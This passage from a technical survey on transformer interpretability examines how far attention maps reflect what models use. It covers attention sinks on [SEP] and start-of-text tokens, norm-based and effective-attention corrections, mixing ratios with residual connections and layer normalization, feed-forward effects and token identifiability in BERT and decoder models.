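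How much this undermines an attention map depends on what someone claims from it. In the first example, the head did give the middle token a weight of 0.6, but the output did not depend on that weight being large, because the head could have given that token zero weight and still produced 2.0. Most changes to the weights do alter the output, however. For example, (0.6, 0.2, 0.2) gives 1.6. Unless a transformed vector is zero, a change has no effect only if several weights move together in exact proportions.

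Experiments with current decoders suggest that the weights a model actually computes are informative, even if others would have given the same output. Mudarisov, Burtsev and State (2026), in *Retrieval Capacity of Self-Attention Under Competition*, studied nine models with 1 to 24 billion parameters. At every head, layer and position they kept only the tokens with the largest attention weights and set all other weights to zero. Fairly small sets kept the models' prediction loss close to normal, while random sets of the same size did much worse. Ranking tokens by weight times value length, instead of by weight alone, clearly helped Llama-2-7B but made little difference to most of the others. (The "effective attention set size" that they report is the number of tokens a model needs, and is unrelated to effective attention.)

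Joshi, Dixit and colleagues (2026), in *Inference Time Context Sparsity*, use a version of the non-uniqueness theorem to argue that models should attend to far fewer tokens. They point out that the output vector would need about a million components to distinguish every possible distribution of attention over a million tokens. The theorem implies that a small set of tokens could reproduce any one head output, but not that these tokens are the ones with the largest weights. In their tests, restricting attention to the top-scoring 2% of tokens reduced Qwen2.5-1.5B's score on a set of hard retrieval tasks from 60 to 38, while the 72-billion-parameter version lost no more than 3 points. The theorem applies to both models, so it can't explain why the smaller one lost so much more.

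## Heads that attend to separators and punctuation

BERT's [SEP] token became the main test case for both corrections because Clark and colleagues had proposed that the heavy attention to it in the middle layers is a no-op. Weighted norms and effective attention both support this claim for BERT. Later experiments on decoders complicate it by showing that a heavily attended token can matter a great deal even when its value vector is short.

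### The original evidence

Clark and colleagues found that heads updating [SEP] put more than 90 percent of their attention weight on the two [SEP] tokens. This counts against a rival explanation, that [SEP] gathers a summary of its segment for other positions to use, because those heads should then attend broadly over the segment.

Individual heads seemed to attend to [SEP] when the relation they usually track didn't apply to the current word. For example, the layer 8 head that links direct objects to their verbs attends mostly to [SEP] when it updates a word that isn't a noun. An adverb is not the object of any verb, so the head has no verb to link it to.

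The team then computed the derivative of BERT's training loss with respect to each attention weight. From layer 5 onwards, where attention to [SEP] becomes heavy, the derivatives for [SEP] are very small. They concluded that attending more or less to [SEP] hardly changes BERT's outputs.

The chain rule shows what this derivative measures. If g_i is the derivative of the loss with respect to a head's output at position i, then

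∂loss/∂α_ij = g_i · f(x_j)

The derivative is small if the transformed vector f(x_j) is short or points in a direction that barely affects the loss. But the derivative measures the effect of changing one attention weight while the others stay fixed, which a softmax doesn't allow. If [SEP] loses weight, other tokens must gain it, and the derivative for [SEP] leaves out the effect of that gain.

### Large weights on short vectors

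Kobayashi and colleagues measured the lengths directly. For each type of token, they correlated the attention weight with the length of the transformed vector, using every head and layer of BERT-base. Their counts also imply roughly how many tokens of each type a passage contains:

| Token type | Tokens per passage | Spearman correlation |
|---|---|---|
| [SEP] | 2 | −0.69 |
| [CLS] | 1 | −0.34 |
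| Periods and commas | about 10 | −0.25 |
| All others | about 110 | −0.06 |

(An appendix describes these as correlations between weights and weighted norms. That is probably a slip, because weights vary so much more than lengths that the figure for ordinary tokens would then be strongly positive.)

The transformed vector of [SEP] tends to be short when [SEP] receives a large attention weight, while ordinary words show almost no such relationship. The vector's length doesn't depend on the position being updated, so the negative correlation must come from differences between heads, layers and passages. Heads that attend heavily to [SEP] tend to have value and output matrices that shrink its vector.

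When the team added up the weighted norms for each type of token, the totals for [SEP], [CLS] and punctuation were generally small, although their attention weights were large. They took this as support for the no-op hypothesis. They also found large attention weights on vectors with small norms at the end-of-sentence token of a translation model, so the pattern is not unique to BERT.

A small total for [SEP] shows that short vectors cancel most of the effect of the large weights, but not that a [SEP] token contributes less than a typical word. Even if every token in a passage contributed equally, the two [SEP] tokens would supply less than 2 percent of the total.

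### Effective attention to delimiters

Effective attention also removes the [SEP] peak in BERT's middle layers, and Brunner and colleagues found that it removes a second peak, on periods and commas in layers 10 to 12. Punctuation still receives more effective attention overall than [CLS] or [SEP], but this may only be because punctuation is so common. If attention were spread evenly across tokens, periods and commas would receive about 8 percent of it and [SEP] less than 2 percent.

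The two corrections agree about [SEP] partly because both respond to the same short vector. Suppose a head puts most of its weight on a delimiter, and the transformed vectors are single numbers:

| | Delimiter | First word | Second word |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention weight | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Transformed vector | 0.1 | 1 | 2 |
| Weighted norm | 0.08 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| Effective attention | 0.008 | 0.076 | 0.152 |

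The delimiter has 80 percent of the attention weight, 21 percent of the weighted norm and 3 percent of the effective attention. Effective attention falls furthest because the delimiter's large weight does not separately affect it. The agreement between weighted norm and effective attention therefore does not count as two independent confirmations of the no-op hypothesis.

The corrections give different results for [CLS]. Sun and Marasović measured how much attention the [CLS] position gives each type of token in the last layer of BERT, fine-tuned on five tasks. In the raw maps, [SEP] was among the top two types on four of the tasks. With effective attention it kept that prominence only on SST-2, and punctuation declined too, while nouns, verbs and pronouns gained. But [CLS] received about as much effective attention as raw attention, both from itself and from other words. Kobayashi and colleagues,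 by contrast, had found that both [CLS] and [SEP] contributed little.

Sun and Marasović noted the conflict and left it for future work. Differences between the models may explain part of it. Kobayashi and colleagues studied BERT before any task training. Task training changes the role of [CLS], because the classifier reads its final vector. The measures could also disagree within a single model. Effective attention keeps the full weight of a short vector if no combination of the other tokens' vectors can reproduce its direction. This plausibly applies to [CLS], since it's the only token of its kind in the input. The SST-2 exception is easier to explain, because its inputs are single sentences from film reviews, mostly shorter than 64 tokens, and effective and raw attention should be identical at that length.

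### Why a head would attend to a token that adds little

Softmax weights must sum to 1, so a head can't set them all to zero. Even when the pattern it responds to is absent, it outputs a weighted average of value vectors. Spreading the weight evenly would add the average of all the value vectors in the text, which is usually not zero. Putting nearly all the weight on a token with a short value vector gives an output close to zero. [SEP] suits this because it appears in every input and BERT's training program never masks it.

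Decoders show the same behaviour, usually at the first token, and researchers call it an attention sink. *Attention Sink in Transformers* (2026), a survey, treats the concentrated attention in BERT and RoBERTa as the same phenomenon and also reports it in image and multimodal models. In *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models*, Gu, Pang and colleagues (2024) counted a head as having a sink if the first token received an average weight above 0.3 in 64-token inputs. By this measure, 77 percent of heads in GPT2-XL had one, as did 97 percent in Mistral-7B and 99 percent in LLaMA3-8B. Random strings of tokens still produced sinks in 91 percent of LLaMA3-8B's heads, so a sink can form even when the first token means nothing in context.

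In LLaMA3-8B, the first token has a much shorter value vector than the average of the other tokens, as [SEP] does in BERT. Its key is also short, but the token still attracts attention because its key points in nearly the same direction as the other positions' queries, which makes the dot products large.

Gu and colleagues went beyond correlation by training small models, with about 60 million parameters, in which they controlled the sink's value vector themselves. They gave each head an extra slot that it could attend to, with a learned key and a fixed value vector. When that vector was zero, 73 percent of heads used the slot as a sink and none used the first token. In the ordinary model, 18 percent of heads had a sink at the first token. The extra slot did not hurt prediction, with a loss of 3.72 against 3.73 (lower is better). The team then made the fixed value vector longer and trained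 the model again each time:

| Length of the slot's value vector | Heads with a sink at the slot | Heads with a sink at the first token |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 73.3% | 0.0% |
| 1 | 70.0% | 0.1% |
| 5 | 44.4% | 3.7% |
| 20 | 1.5% | 25.9% |

As the slot's vector got longer, heads stopped attending to it and shifted back to the first token, whose value vector could still shrink during training. This is the best evidence that heads put surplus weight where it adds little, because the experimenters set the lengths themselves and attention changed in response.

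Gu and colleagues also tested whether the sum-to-1 rule causes sinks. They replaced the softmax with a sigmoid function, which computes each weight separately, so all the weights can be low at once. Sinks fell to 0.4 percent of heads, and the loss improved slightly to 3.70. When they divided the sigmoid weights by their total, so that they summed to 1 again, sinks returned in 30 percent of heads. In a model with 1 billion parameters, removing the rule reduced sinks from 45 to 2.5 percent of heads, although the loss rose slightly, from 3.07 to 3.10. To count sinks when the weights didn't sum to 1, they rescaled the weights afterwards. They conclude that the rule is at least part of the cause.

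Other designs give heads a direct way to do nothing, as Kobayashi and colleagues had suggested in 2020. *Garbage Attention in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a 2023 proposal by Miller to add a constant c to the softmax denominator:

α_ij = exp(s_ij) / (c + Σ_k exp(s_ik))

Here s_ij is the score from position i to position j. If all the scores are very low, all the weights approach zero. The zero-valued slot in Gu and colleagues' experiment works the same way, except that a query-dependent term replaces the constant. Another option is gated attention, which regulates how much information passes through. *One Token Is Enough* (2026) notes that gating can suppress sinks but adds parameters and complicates the architecture.

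These designs also change how to read a map. With Miller's constant, a low row total means that the head is adding little. If a gate controls the head's output, a map could show strong attention to a word while the gate blocks nearly all of the result, so an analyst would also need to record the gate's value.

### Whether a short vector means no effect

When a delimiter receives heavy attention, zeroing its value can have a very different effect from deleting the token. In the example with one delimiter and two words, zeroing the delimiter's value lowers the output from 0.38 to 0.30. Deleting the delimiter raises each word's weight from 0.1 to 0.5, which raises the output to 1.5. The head's original output is small only because the delimiter absorbs most of the attention weight.

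*Garbage Attention in Large Language Models* cites work by Barbero and colleagues in which removing the start-of-text token at inference substantially degraded decoder models that had been trained with it. Removing the token eliminates both its value vector and its ability to absorb attention weight, so we can't tell from this result alone which one the models needed.

*On the Nature of Attention Sink that Shapes Decoding Strategy in Omni-LLMs* (2026) more directly targets the attention that sinks absorb, in models that process sound and video as well as text. Sink tokens in these models have keys of nearly zero length. Zeroing the strongest component of those keys substantially reduced the attention that sinks received across layers. Removing the dominant components also lowered the scores of Qwen2.5-Omni and SALMONN2+ on two benchmarks. The paper concludes that the keys carry functional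 information. The keys clearly help direct attention, but the lower scores don't show that sinks hold information about the input, because the scores may have dropped when attention shifted to other tokens.

The sink's value vector can matter too. In *Contribution Weights*, Cunningham and Muça Cirone (2026) gradually scaled the first token's value vectors down to zero in layers 2 to 30 of Llama-3.1-8B, without redistributing the attention weights. As the vectors shrank, perplexity on 128 passages of 1,024 tokens rose steadily, meaning the model predicted the text less well.

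One reason may be that small contributions accumulate. The experiment changed nearly every layer at once, and each layer adds up the outputs of many heads. If each of the twelve heads in a BERT-base layer contributed a vector of length 0.1 in the same direction, their sum would have length 1.2. A decoder's start-of-text token also has the same value vectors for every input, so its contribution always points in the same direction within a given head. The rest of the model can learn to depend on such an offset during training, even though it contains no information about the text.

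Cunningham and Muça Cirone focus instead on the direction of the sink's value vector. Earlier accounts, which they trace to Bondarenko and colleagues and to Guo and colleagues, held that sinks deactivate heads by driving their outputs towards zero. They found that the sink's value vector also points partly against those of other tokens. Its cosine with them is about −0.2 on average, while their cosine with one another is about +0.2. (Cosine is 1 for vectors pointing the same way, 0 at right angles and −1 for opposites.) They argue that many small attention weights on ordinary tokens would otherwise add up to an unwanted contribution in the direction those tokens' value vectors share, and that the sink cancels it.

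To see how large this effect could be, suppose that the sink's value vector has length 0.2, all the others have length 1, and the cosines match the reported values. If a head gives the sink no weight and attends evenly to many other tokens, its output has a length of about 0.45. As the sink's weight increases, the output shrinks to a minimum of 0.14 at 75 percent, then grows to 0.20 when the sink receives all the weight. Cunningham and Muça Cirone observed this kind of curve in Llama and treat it as a sign of active suppression. But a sink whose value vector is at right angles to the others would produce a similar curve, with a minimum of 0.18 at 83 percent, so the measured cosines are better evidence of opposition than the shape of the curve.

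The objection that weighted norms ignore direction is especially strong for sinks. Cunningham and Muça Cirone defined a token's contribution as the projection of its weighted vector onto the layer's whole output, then tested how well simpler quantities predict it. For tokens after the first, attention weight times relative length explained 58 percent of the variance. For the first token it explained only 16 percent, while length and direction without the attention weight explained 73 percent.

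Masked diffusion language models generate text by filling in blanks over repeated steps, and their sinks can move or vanish between steps. *Sink-Aware Pruning for Diffusion Language Models* (2026) cites work by Rulli and colleagues in which masking the strongest sinks reduced performance only slightly. These models attend in both directions, as BERT does, so masking [SEP] may do less harm than masking a decoder's first token. The small derivatives in BERT don't show whether this is true, because they don't account for where the attention weight would go if [SEP] were masked.

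Removing the start-of-text token can affect a model differently from removing a head that attends to it. *Garbage Attention in Large Language Models* argues that the token can be important to the model as a whole while some of the heads that specialize in attending to it are expendable. A head that always puts nearly all its weight on this token adds little for any word, so removing the head may be harmless. Removing the token disturbs every head that uses it, including heads that are useful for other words.

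### What punctuation can carry

In a decoder, the first token can attend only to itself, so its vector can't contain anything about the text that follows. But a period in the middle of a passage can attend to everything before it, and later words can then read from its position. Periods can also act as sinks, as Gu and colleagues note, so heavy attention to a period could be a no-op or a way of retrieving information.

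*Punctuation and Predicates in Language Models* (2025) finds evidence that GPT-2 retrieves information stored at punctuation positions. In layers 7 to 11, the model could still answer questions when the experimenters set the vectors of almost all tokens to zero, as long as they kept those of periods and question marks. Zeroing only the periods and question marks made performance collapse. Some of the effect may come from the format of the questions. If a prompt ends with a question mark, a decoder predicts the answer from that position, so zeroing it would hurt performance whatever role punctuation plays in general.

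The pattern was much weaker in newer models. In a DeepSeek model, punctuation was sufficient in the first and last layers and necessary only in the first. In a Gemma model, it was sufficient in layers 12, 15 and 17, but it was not both sufficient and necessary in any layer. GPT-2's reliance on punctuation is evidently not a general property of decoders.

*LLM-Microscope* (2025) reports that deleting punctuation and common function words from the input consistently lowered scores on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions, and on a version of BABILong, which tests reasoning over long texts. It attributes this to contextual information that models store at these tokens. But deletion doesn't isolate that effect, because it also makes sentences harder to parse, even for people, moves the remaining words closer together and produces text unlike most of what the model trained on. Zeroing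 vectors inside the network, as in the GPT-2 experiment, is a more direct test because it leaves the wording intact.

BERT's weighted norms don't rule out a similar role for punctuation. The correlation of −0.25 for periods and commas is much weaker than the −0.69 for [SEP], and the small totals are averages over the twelve heads in each layer, so a few heads could read useful information from periods while most only put spare weight there. *A Primer in BERTology* (2020) warned against the common practice of excluding special tokens from attention studies, because conclusions from the remaining words are unreliable if attention to the special tokens matters when the model runs. The same caution applies to punctuation, so an analyst would have to check individual heads before assuming their attention to periods conveys no useful information.

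## How much the residual connection and the rest of the layer change the picture

A head that puts nearly all its weight on [SEP] adds little to a position's vector. Attention as a whole may also add little, because the residual connection carries a full copy of the position's own vector past every head. Kobayashi and colleagues tested this in 2021 by extending the vector sum from a single head to the attention block, which includes all the heads in a layer, the residual connection and the layer normalization that follows. Measured by attention weights alone, 97 percent of what BERT-base puts into a position comes from other positions. Measured over the whole block, the figure is 19 percent.

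### One term for each position

Before normalization, the vector at position i is

y = x_i + Σ_j Σ_h α^h_ij f^h(x_j)

where h runs over the heads. This is already a sum with one term per position. Another position j contributes y_j = Σ_h α^h_ij f^h(x_j), and position i itself contributes the residual x_i plus whatever the heads draw from x_i.

Layer normalization seems to get in the way, because it treats the sum as a whole:

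LN(y) = γ ⊙ (y − m(y)) / s(y) + β

Here m(y) and s(y) are the mean and standard deviation of the vector's components, γ and β are learned scales and shifts, and ⊙ multiplies component by component. The mean of a sum is the sum of the means, so the subtraction splits into one part per term, and so does the multiplication by γ. The standard deviation doesn't split. But for any one input it is a single number, so an analyst can hold it at the value the network computed and divide every term by it:

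LN(y) = Σ_j γ ⊙ (y_j − m(y_j)) / s(y) + β

Suppose the vectors have three components, the position's own term is (5, 1, 0), and the context term, the total from all other positions, is (1, 2, 0). Their sum is (6, 3, 0), with a mean of 3 and a standard deviation of 2.45. Leaving out γ and β, normalization gives (1.22, 0, −1.22). Subtracting each term's own mean and dividing by 2.45 gives (1.22, −0.41, −0.82) for the own term and (0, 0.41, −0.41) for the context term, which add up to the normalized vector apart from rounding. Normalizing the context term by itself would give (0, 1.22, −1.22), which is three times as long as its part of the normalized sum.

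Kobayashi and colleagues call this decomposition exact. *Left-Right Symmetry Breaking in CLIP-style Vision-Language Models Trained on Synthetic Spatial-Relation Data* (2026) uses the same step to separate word content from word position and calls it approximate, because the parts remain coupled through the standard deviation. Both are right, since the terms add up exactly for a given input but can't be used to predict the effect of removing one. In the example, removing the context term would lower the standard deviation to 2.16 and make the own term 13 percent longer.

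### The mixing ratio

The mixing ratio compares the length of the context term with the length of the own term:

mixing ratio = ‖context term‖ / ( ‖context term‖ + ‖own term‖ )

The standard deviation divides both terms, so it cancels out of the ratio. Normalization can therefore change the ratio only through the learned scales γ and the subtraction of the mean.

To complete the example, suppose the layer has one head, which gives the position itself a weight of 0.1 and other positions a total of 0.9. The own term (5, 1, 0) is the sum of a residual of (4.5, 1, 0) and an attention part of (0.5, 0, 0), and γ is (1, 0.5, 0.5). The table gives the share from other positions under five measures, for this example and two real models. The figures for the real models are averages over all layers and tokens in the 992 Wikipedia passages from Clark and colleagues' study.

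| What the measure includes | Example | BERT-base | RoBERTa-base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention weights | 90% | 97.1% | 95.8% |
| Lengths of the attention vectors | 82% | 85.2% | 84.4% |
| Attention weights, with the residual counted equally | 45% | 48.6% | 47.9% |
| Lengths, with the measured residual | 30% | 22.3% | 19.6% |
| Lengths, with residual and normalization | 18% | 18.8% | 16.2% |

The first figure for BERT is high mainly because the passages are long. They average 122 tokens, so evenly spread attention would give 99.2 percent to other positions. On film-review sentences averaging 25 tokens, the figure from weights falls to 92.5 percent, but the fully corrected figure hardly changes, at 18.5 percent.

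Using lengths instead of weights lowers the share to 85.2 percent, which still suggests that the layer mostly mixes. The third row adds the residual connection using the assumption in attention rollout, a 2020 method, that the residual and the attention weights have equal influence. This halves the first figure and caps the share at 50 percent for every position. With the actual residual, the average is less than half of what equal weighting implies, and individual positions range from 2.0 to 65.7 percent, so some exceed the cap. Replacing one half with a smaller constant would correct the average but not account for the variation between positions.

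The fully corrected ratio is stable across training runs. In 25 copies of BERT-base trained from different random starting points, it averaged 17.5 percent, with a standard deviation of 0.4 points. The ratio does vary with model size, from 37 percent in BERT-tiny, which has two layers, to 15 percent in BERT-large, which has 24. This may be because mixing in a smaller model is spread over fewer layers, so more of it happens in each one.

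The numerator of the mixing ratio is the length of the summed context vectors, so vectors that point in different directions partly cancel. Suppose 100 other positions each contribute a vector of length 1, all at right angles to one another, and the position's own term has length 40. The sum of the context vectors has length 10, which gives a mixing ratio of 20 percent. This ratio measures how far the block moves the position's vector. Adding the 100 separate lengths instead, as a reader would by adding up the cells of a corrected map, would give 71 percent. A corrected map can therefore have a lot of total length off the diagonal even when the mixing ratio is low.

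The value bias also distorts the ratio slightly. The 2021 formula keeps this constant vector inside f, so most of it counts as context. Later work by the same researchers on feed-forward networks moves the bias into a separate term.

### Which positions take in more context

In BERT-base, the mixing ratio tends to fall with depth, and in RoBERTa-base it falls almost without exception (the rank correlation with depth is −0.98). The [MASK] token departs from this pattern, with a ratio of 19 to 30 percent in the middle and late layers of BERT-base, compared with 15 to 20 percent for all tokens. This makes sense because the model has to predict the missing word from its context, whereas for most other tokens it only has to reproduce a word already in the input. [MASK] also had relatively high ratios in other model sizes and on other kinds of text.

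In BERT-base, common words also take in more context than rare ones. The correlation between a token's frequency rank, where 1 is the most common, and its mixing ratio is −0.54. Kobayashi and colleagues interpret this as a second way in which BERT discounts common words, in addition to the short vectors that such words send to other positions. This finding is less secure than the others, because the average correlation across the 25 retrained copies was only −0.36, and in BERT-mini it was +0.42.

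### Why attention adds so little

If the heads added vectors as long as the residual, the ratio would be close to 50 percent. They add shorter ones, and the researchers offer two reasons. First, the value and output matrices shrink the vectors. To estimate by how much, the researchers treated all the heads in a layer as if they used the same attention weights, which merges their matrices into one, and calculated how that matrix would change the length of a random vector. In BERT-base, it multiplies the length by 0.88 on average. Second, heads put large weights on tokens with short transformed vectors, such as [SEP]. Normalization then reduces the ratio further, which the researchers attribute to learned scales that are larger for the components where the residual is large.

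The team also reported each part of this account for other models, which makes it possible to check:

| Model | Layers | Change in length from the matrices | Mixing ratio before normalization | Mixing ratio after normalization |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-tiny | 2 | × 1.86 | 37.8% | 37.3% |
| BERT-mini | 4 | × 1.24 | 27.2% | 26.4% |
| BERT-small | 4 | × 1.31 | 29.6% | 27.2% |
| BERT-medium | 8 | × 0.87 | 20.9% | 18.7% |
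| BERT-base | 12 | × 0.88 | 22.3% | 18.8% |
| BERT-large | 24 | × 0.80 | 19.1% | 14.9% |
| RoBERTa-base | 12 | × 1.30 | 19.6% | 16.2% |
| RoBERTa-large | 24 | × 0.94 | 19.8% | 19.7% |

The matrices can explain only a small part of the drop in the ratio. Multiplying the context term's length by 0.88 would lower the ratio from 50 percent to about 47, whereas a ratio of 22.3 percent requires a context term only 0.29 times as long as the own term. Among the BERT models, those whose matrices shrink vectors have lower ratios, but RoBERTa-base has one of the lowest ratios in the table even though its matrices lengthen vectors by 30 percent. The learned scales matter in most of these models but make practically no difference in RoBERTa-large.

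Averaging probably accounts for much of the rest, because vectors that point in different directions partly cancel. The average of 100 equally long vectors at right angles to one another is only a tenth as long as each of them. *Measuring the Mixing of Contextual Information in the Transformer* (Ferrando, Gállego and Costa-jussà, 2022) measured these directions on 500 film-review sentences. The vectors leaving an attention block all point in fairly similar directions, but the terms that sum to them are much more spread out, and in the first layers they point almost randomly. Cancellation can't explain the differences between layers, however, because it should be strongest in the early layers, and in BERT-base those tend to have the highest mixing ratios.

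### Whether a small share means a small effect

Studies by Michel and colleagues and by Kovaleva and colleagues found that many attention heads could be removed, or forced to spread their attention evenly, with little change in performance and sometimes an improvement. Kobayashi and colleagues suggest that the low mixing ratio may explain this, since the residual connection and the normalization suppress most of what the heads produce.

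They did not remove any heads, and their own figures for [MASK] are evidence against judging a term's importance by its size. BERT gives every masked word the same initial vector, apart from differences in position and segment, so all other information about the missing word must reach that position through attention. Yet even in the middle and late layers, the context term supplies only 19 to 30 percent at [MASK]. Since a share of that size can carry all this information, a 15 percent share elsewhere can hardly be called negligible.

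Context can have a large effect even when the mixing ratio is low, because later parts of the network respond to particular directions in a vector. Suppose the own term is (10, 0) and the context term is (0, 1), which gives a mixing ratio of 9 percent. If the model chooses between two words according to the sign of the second component, the context term alone decides the outcome. Removing a head with a short output is safe only if that output is also small in the directions that later parts use, or if other heads supply the same information, and the mixing ratio measures neither of these.

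Mickus, Paperno and Constant (2022), in *How to Dissect a Muppet*, provide a more direct test. They split BERT-base's vectors by component instead of by position, writing the final vector as the sum of four terms: the input vector, the outputs of all attention heads, the outputs of all feed-forward networks, and the accumulated biases, each rescaled by the normalizations that come after it. They measure a term's importance by projecting it onto the whole vector and dividing by the vector's length, so the four shares add up to 1. On 10,000 sentences from the European Parliament, the attention share did not average above 0.3 in any layer, while the feed-forward share was 0.4 or more in most layers. The input's share was 0.045 by the last layer. This is compatible with a mixing ratio below 20 percent per layer, because twelve layers that each kept 81 percent would leave about 8 percent of the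 input even without any feed-forward networks, if such shares simply multiplied.

Mickus and colleagues then tried to recover the original tokens in BERT's fill-in-the-blank task from some of the terms alone. They used BERT's own final step, which turns a vector into a prediction, and also trained new ones for each combination of terms. The percentages of correct predictions were:

| Terms kept | BERT's own final step | Newly trained final step |
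|---|---|---|
| Attention | 39.6% | 49.3% |
| Feed-forward | 1.4% | 53.8% |
| Feed-forward and biases | 48.8% | 53.7% |
| All four | 57.3% | 55.7% |

A term's share of the vector is a poor guide to how much a task depends on it. The attention term makes up less than a third of the vector, but with BERT's own final step it gives more than two thirds of the full accuracy by itself. The larger feed-forward term is almost useless with that step unless the biases are added to it. In another task, choosing the right sense of an ambiguous word, the attention term alone reached 66.7 percent, compared with 66.0 percent for the complete vector.

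This test doesn't separate the components completely. A feed-forward network works on a vector to which the heads have already added context, so some of the feed-forward term's accuracy comes from that context. The attention term likewise depends on the output of earlier feed-forward networks. Mickus and colleagues acknowledge that the four terms are not independent. For the same reason, their figures don't show what would happen if the model were run again without the heads.

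### How a feed-forward network changes the mix

The feed-forward network works on one position at a time, so it cannot move anything between positions. But its input vector already contains contributions from many positions, and it can strengthen some and suppress others. For example, suppose two hidden units pass on positive numbers unchanged and turn negative ones into zero. Token A contributes 2 to the first unit only, and token B contributes −3 to the second only. B's contribution is larger before the units act, but the second unit turns it into zero, so A accounts for the whole output.

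When both tokens contribute to the same unit, there is no unique way to divide its output between them. If A contributes 3 and B contributes −2, the unit receives their sum, 1, and outputs 1. Applying the unit's function to each contribution separately gives 3 for A and 0 for B, which sum to 3, not 1. If the contributions are instead added one at a time, starting from zero, the split depends on the order. A accounts for 3 and B for −2 if A is added first, while A accounts for 1 and B for 0 if B is added first. The Shapley value, a rule from game theory, averages over all possible orders and assigns 2 to A and −1 to B.

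Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2023), in *Analyzing Feed-Forward Blocks in Transformers through the Lens of Attention Maps*, chose a different rule, integrated gradients. It raises all the contributions from zero to their actual values in step and adds up how much each one changes the output on the way. For a single unit with activation function g and total input S, where g(0) = 0, this comes down to a simple formula:

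share of token j = x_j · g(S) / S

Integrated gradients multiplies every token's contribution to a unit by the same number. In the example, that number is 1, so A receives 3 and B receives −2. The shares always add up to the output, as they do with the Shapley value, but the two rules divide it differently. On ten short inputs to BERT-tiny, both rules gave similar overall results. Larger tests were impractical because Shapley values took more than 15 minutes to compute for a 15-token sentence, while integrated gradients took less than a second. Whether the choice of rule matters in larger models remains an open question.

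Trained feed-forward networks are too nonlinear for a linear approximation to avoid the problem. Mickus and colleagues fitted the best linear map from input to output for each of BERT-base's feed-forward networks, and it left 30 to 60 percent of the variance unexplained.

Kobayashi and colleagues used their rule to draw a corrected map before and after each component, then computed 1 minus the rank correlation between the two maps. A value of 0 means the ordering of the cells stays the same. The feed-forward networks changed the map by an average of 0.21 across layers in BERT-base and 0.15 in GPT-2. The changes were largest in layer 3 and layers 9 to 11 of BERT, and in the early layers of GPT-2.

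The token pairs that feed-forward networks strengthened most were often parts of the same word, compound or fixed phrase, such as "soap" and "opera" or "rather" and "than". How often two tokens occur together in Wikipedia correlated only weakly with how much the networks strengthened the pair (0.06 to 0.14), so co-occurrence alone doesn't explain the effect. The evidence for these categories is modest because one of the researchers sorted the top 50 pairs in each layer by hand.

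The residual connection and normalization that follow the feed-forward network undo much of the change it makes. In most layers, this second residual connection adds a vector more than twice as long as the feed-forward output. Normalization then shrinks a few dimensions in which the feed-forward output is extremely large. When the team left out the 1 percent of dimensions with the smallest learned scales, about 8 of 768, the average change due to the feed-forward networks fell by more than half in BERT, to 0.09, and almost disappeared in GPT-2, falling to 0.02. The researchers suspect that these dimensions signal possible changes to the mix, which normalization then mostly erases.

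There may also be a less interesting explanation. Ferrando and colleagues object to ordinary vector lengths because squaring each component lets a few extreme ones dominate the result. If that happened here, the corrected map before normalization may mostly reflect those 8 components, and the apparent cancellation may be little evidence about the other 760. Repeating the measurement with a length that doesn't square the components would help distinguish the two explanations.

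The feed-forward share that Mickus and colleagues report need not conflict with the long vectors that bypass each feed-forward network. Their share includes the feed-forward outputs of all layers so far, and the bypassing vector in any one layer already contains the outputs of earlier feed-forward networks.

### Decoders that normalize first

BERT and RoBERTa normalize after each residual connection. ModernBERT, GPT-2 and GPT-J normalize the input to each component instead, as *Representation of syntax in LLMs through the lens of linear distance* (2026) sets out, and most current decoders do the same. *Order-Level Attention Similarity Across Language Models* (2025) therefore derived the decomposition again for Llama and Qwen. These models also use a simpler normalization, which divides by the root mean square of the components without subtracting their mean. The output of the attention block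 becomes

y = x_i + Σ_j Σ_h α^h_ij f^h(norm(x_j))

This form is easier to split. The network normalizes each position's vector separately before the heads combine them, so the terms no longer share a standard deviation. But the residual now enters the sum at its full length. *A Conditional No-Hair Theorem for Transformers* (2026) points out that the model never normalizes this running vector, so it gets longer as each layer adds to it. If the heads contribute a context vector of length 2 to an own term of length 10, the mixing ratio is 17 percent. If the own term grows to 40 and the context vector stays at 2, the ratio is 5 percent. So we can't assume that BERT's figure of 18.8 percent applies to a current decoder, where the ratio may fall with depth even if later heads are as useful as earlier ones.

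Measurements on larger decoders so far mostly use other quantities. *How Language Models Compress and Compare* (2026) studied the covariance between token vectors in Pythia-2.8B and Qwen2.5-7B, at the bottleneck where the models compress their representations. It computed the ratio of cross-token to within-token structure before and after each component. Attention lowered this ratio by 4.0 percent on average and the feed-forward network raised it by 2.5 percent, with the same signs for both models on all three datasets. Attention certainly doesn't remove context from a position, so the ratio must measure something other than mixing, but it confirms that the two components can change the relations between tokens in opposite directions. The full decomposition by Kobayashi and colleagues would answer the question more directly, but they tested it on decoders with up to 125 million parameters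 and consider it too computationally demanding for models with billions.

In *The Residual Stream's Effective Depth*, Gahtan, Galil and Bronstein (2026) give another reason not to equate a small change with an idle layer. They measured how quickly vectors become dissimilar from one layer to the next in sixteen decoders and summarized the result as an effective depth. If each of a model's L layers added an equally long vector in an entirely new direction, the effective depth would be 2L/(L + 1), which is below 2 for any L. Neighbouring layers look alike even then, because each one adds to what is already there. Fifteen of the sixteen models scored even lower, which they attribute largely to correlations between the vectors that different layers add, not to unused layers. Small additions in similar directions can build up into a large change over many layers.

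## Whether a position still stands for its word in deeper layers

An analyst who draws a line from "bought" to "house" in a layer 8 attention map assumes that the vector at each position still represents the input word at that position. The low mixing ratios in BERT make this plausible for a single layer, but small changes can add up over the seven layers before layer 8.

Brunner and colleagues pointed out that other common practices depend on the same assumption. Some researchers add up the attention that a position receives across several layers, which makes sense only if the position holds roughly the same content in each. Others train a classifier to predict a property of a word from the vector at that word's position in a deep layer, without checking how much of the vector still concerns the word.

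The share of a vector that comes from the position's own word does not determine whether an analyst can recover that word. Suppose words are numbers from 1 to 9, and a position holds its neighbour's number plus a hundredth of its own. A value of 7.03 then means that the position's own word is 3 and its neighbour's is 7, even though the 3 contributes less than half a percent of the value. Conversely, a vector might consist almost entirely of its own word's content and still leave some doubt about whether that word was "is" or "are", because the two start from similar vectors.

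### Recovering the word

Brunner and colleagues use the term "token identifiability" for how well the input token at a position can be recovered from the vector at that position in a later layer. To measure it, they ran the 408 development examples of MRPC through BERT-base and collected the vectors of 21,723 tokens after every layer. For each layer, they trained a map from these vectors back to the input embeddings, the vectors that BERT starts from. They then applied the map to vectors from sentences not used in training and found the input embedding in the same example that was nearest to the result. They counted a token as identified if that embedding belonged to the right token.

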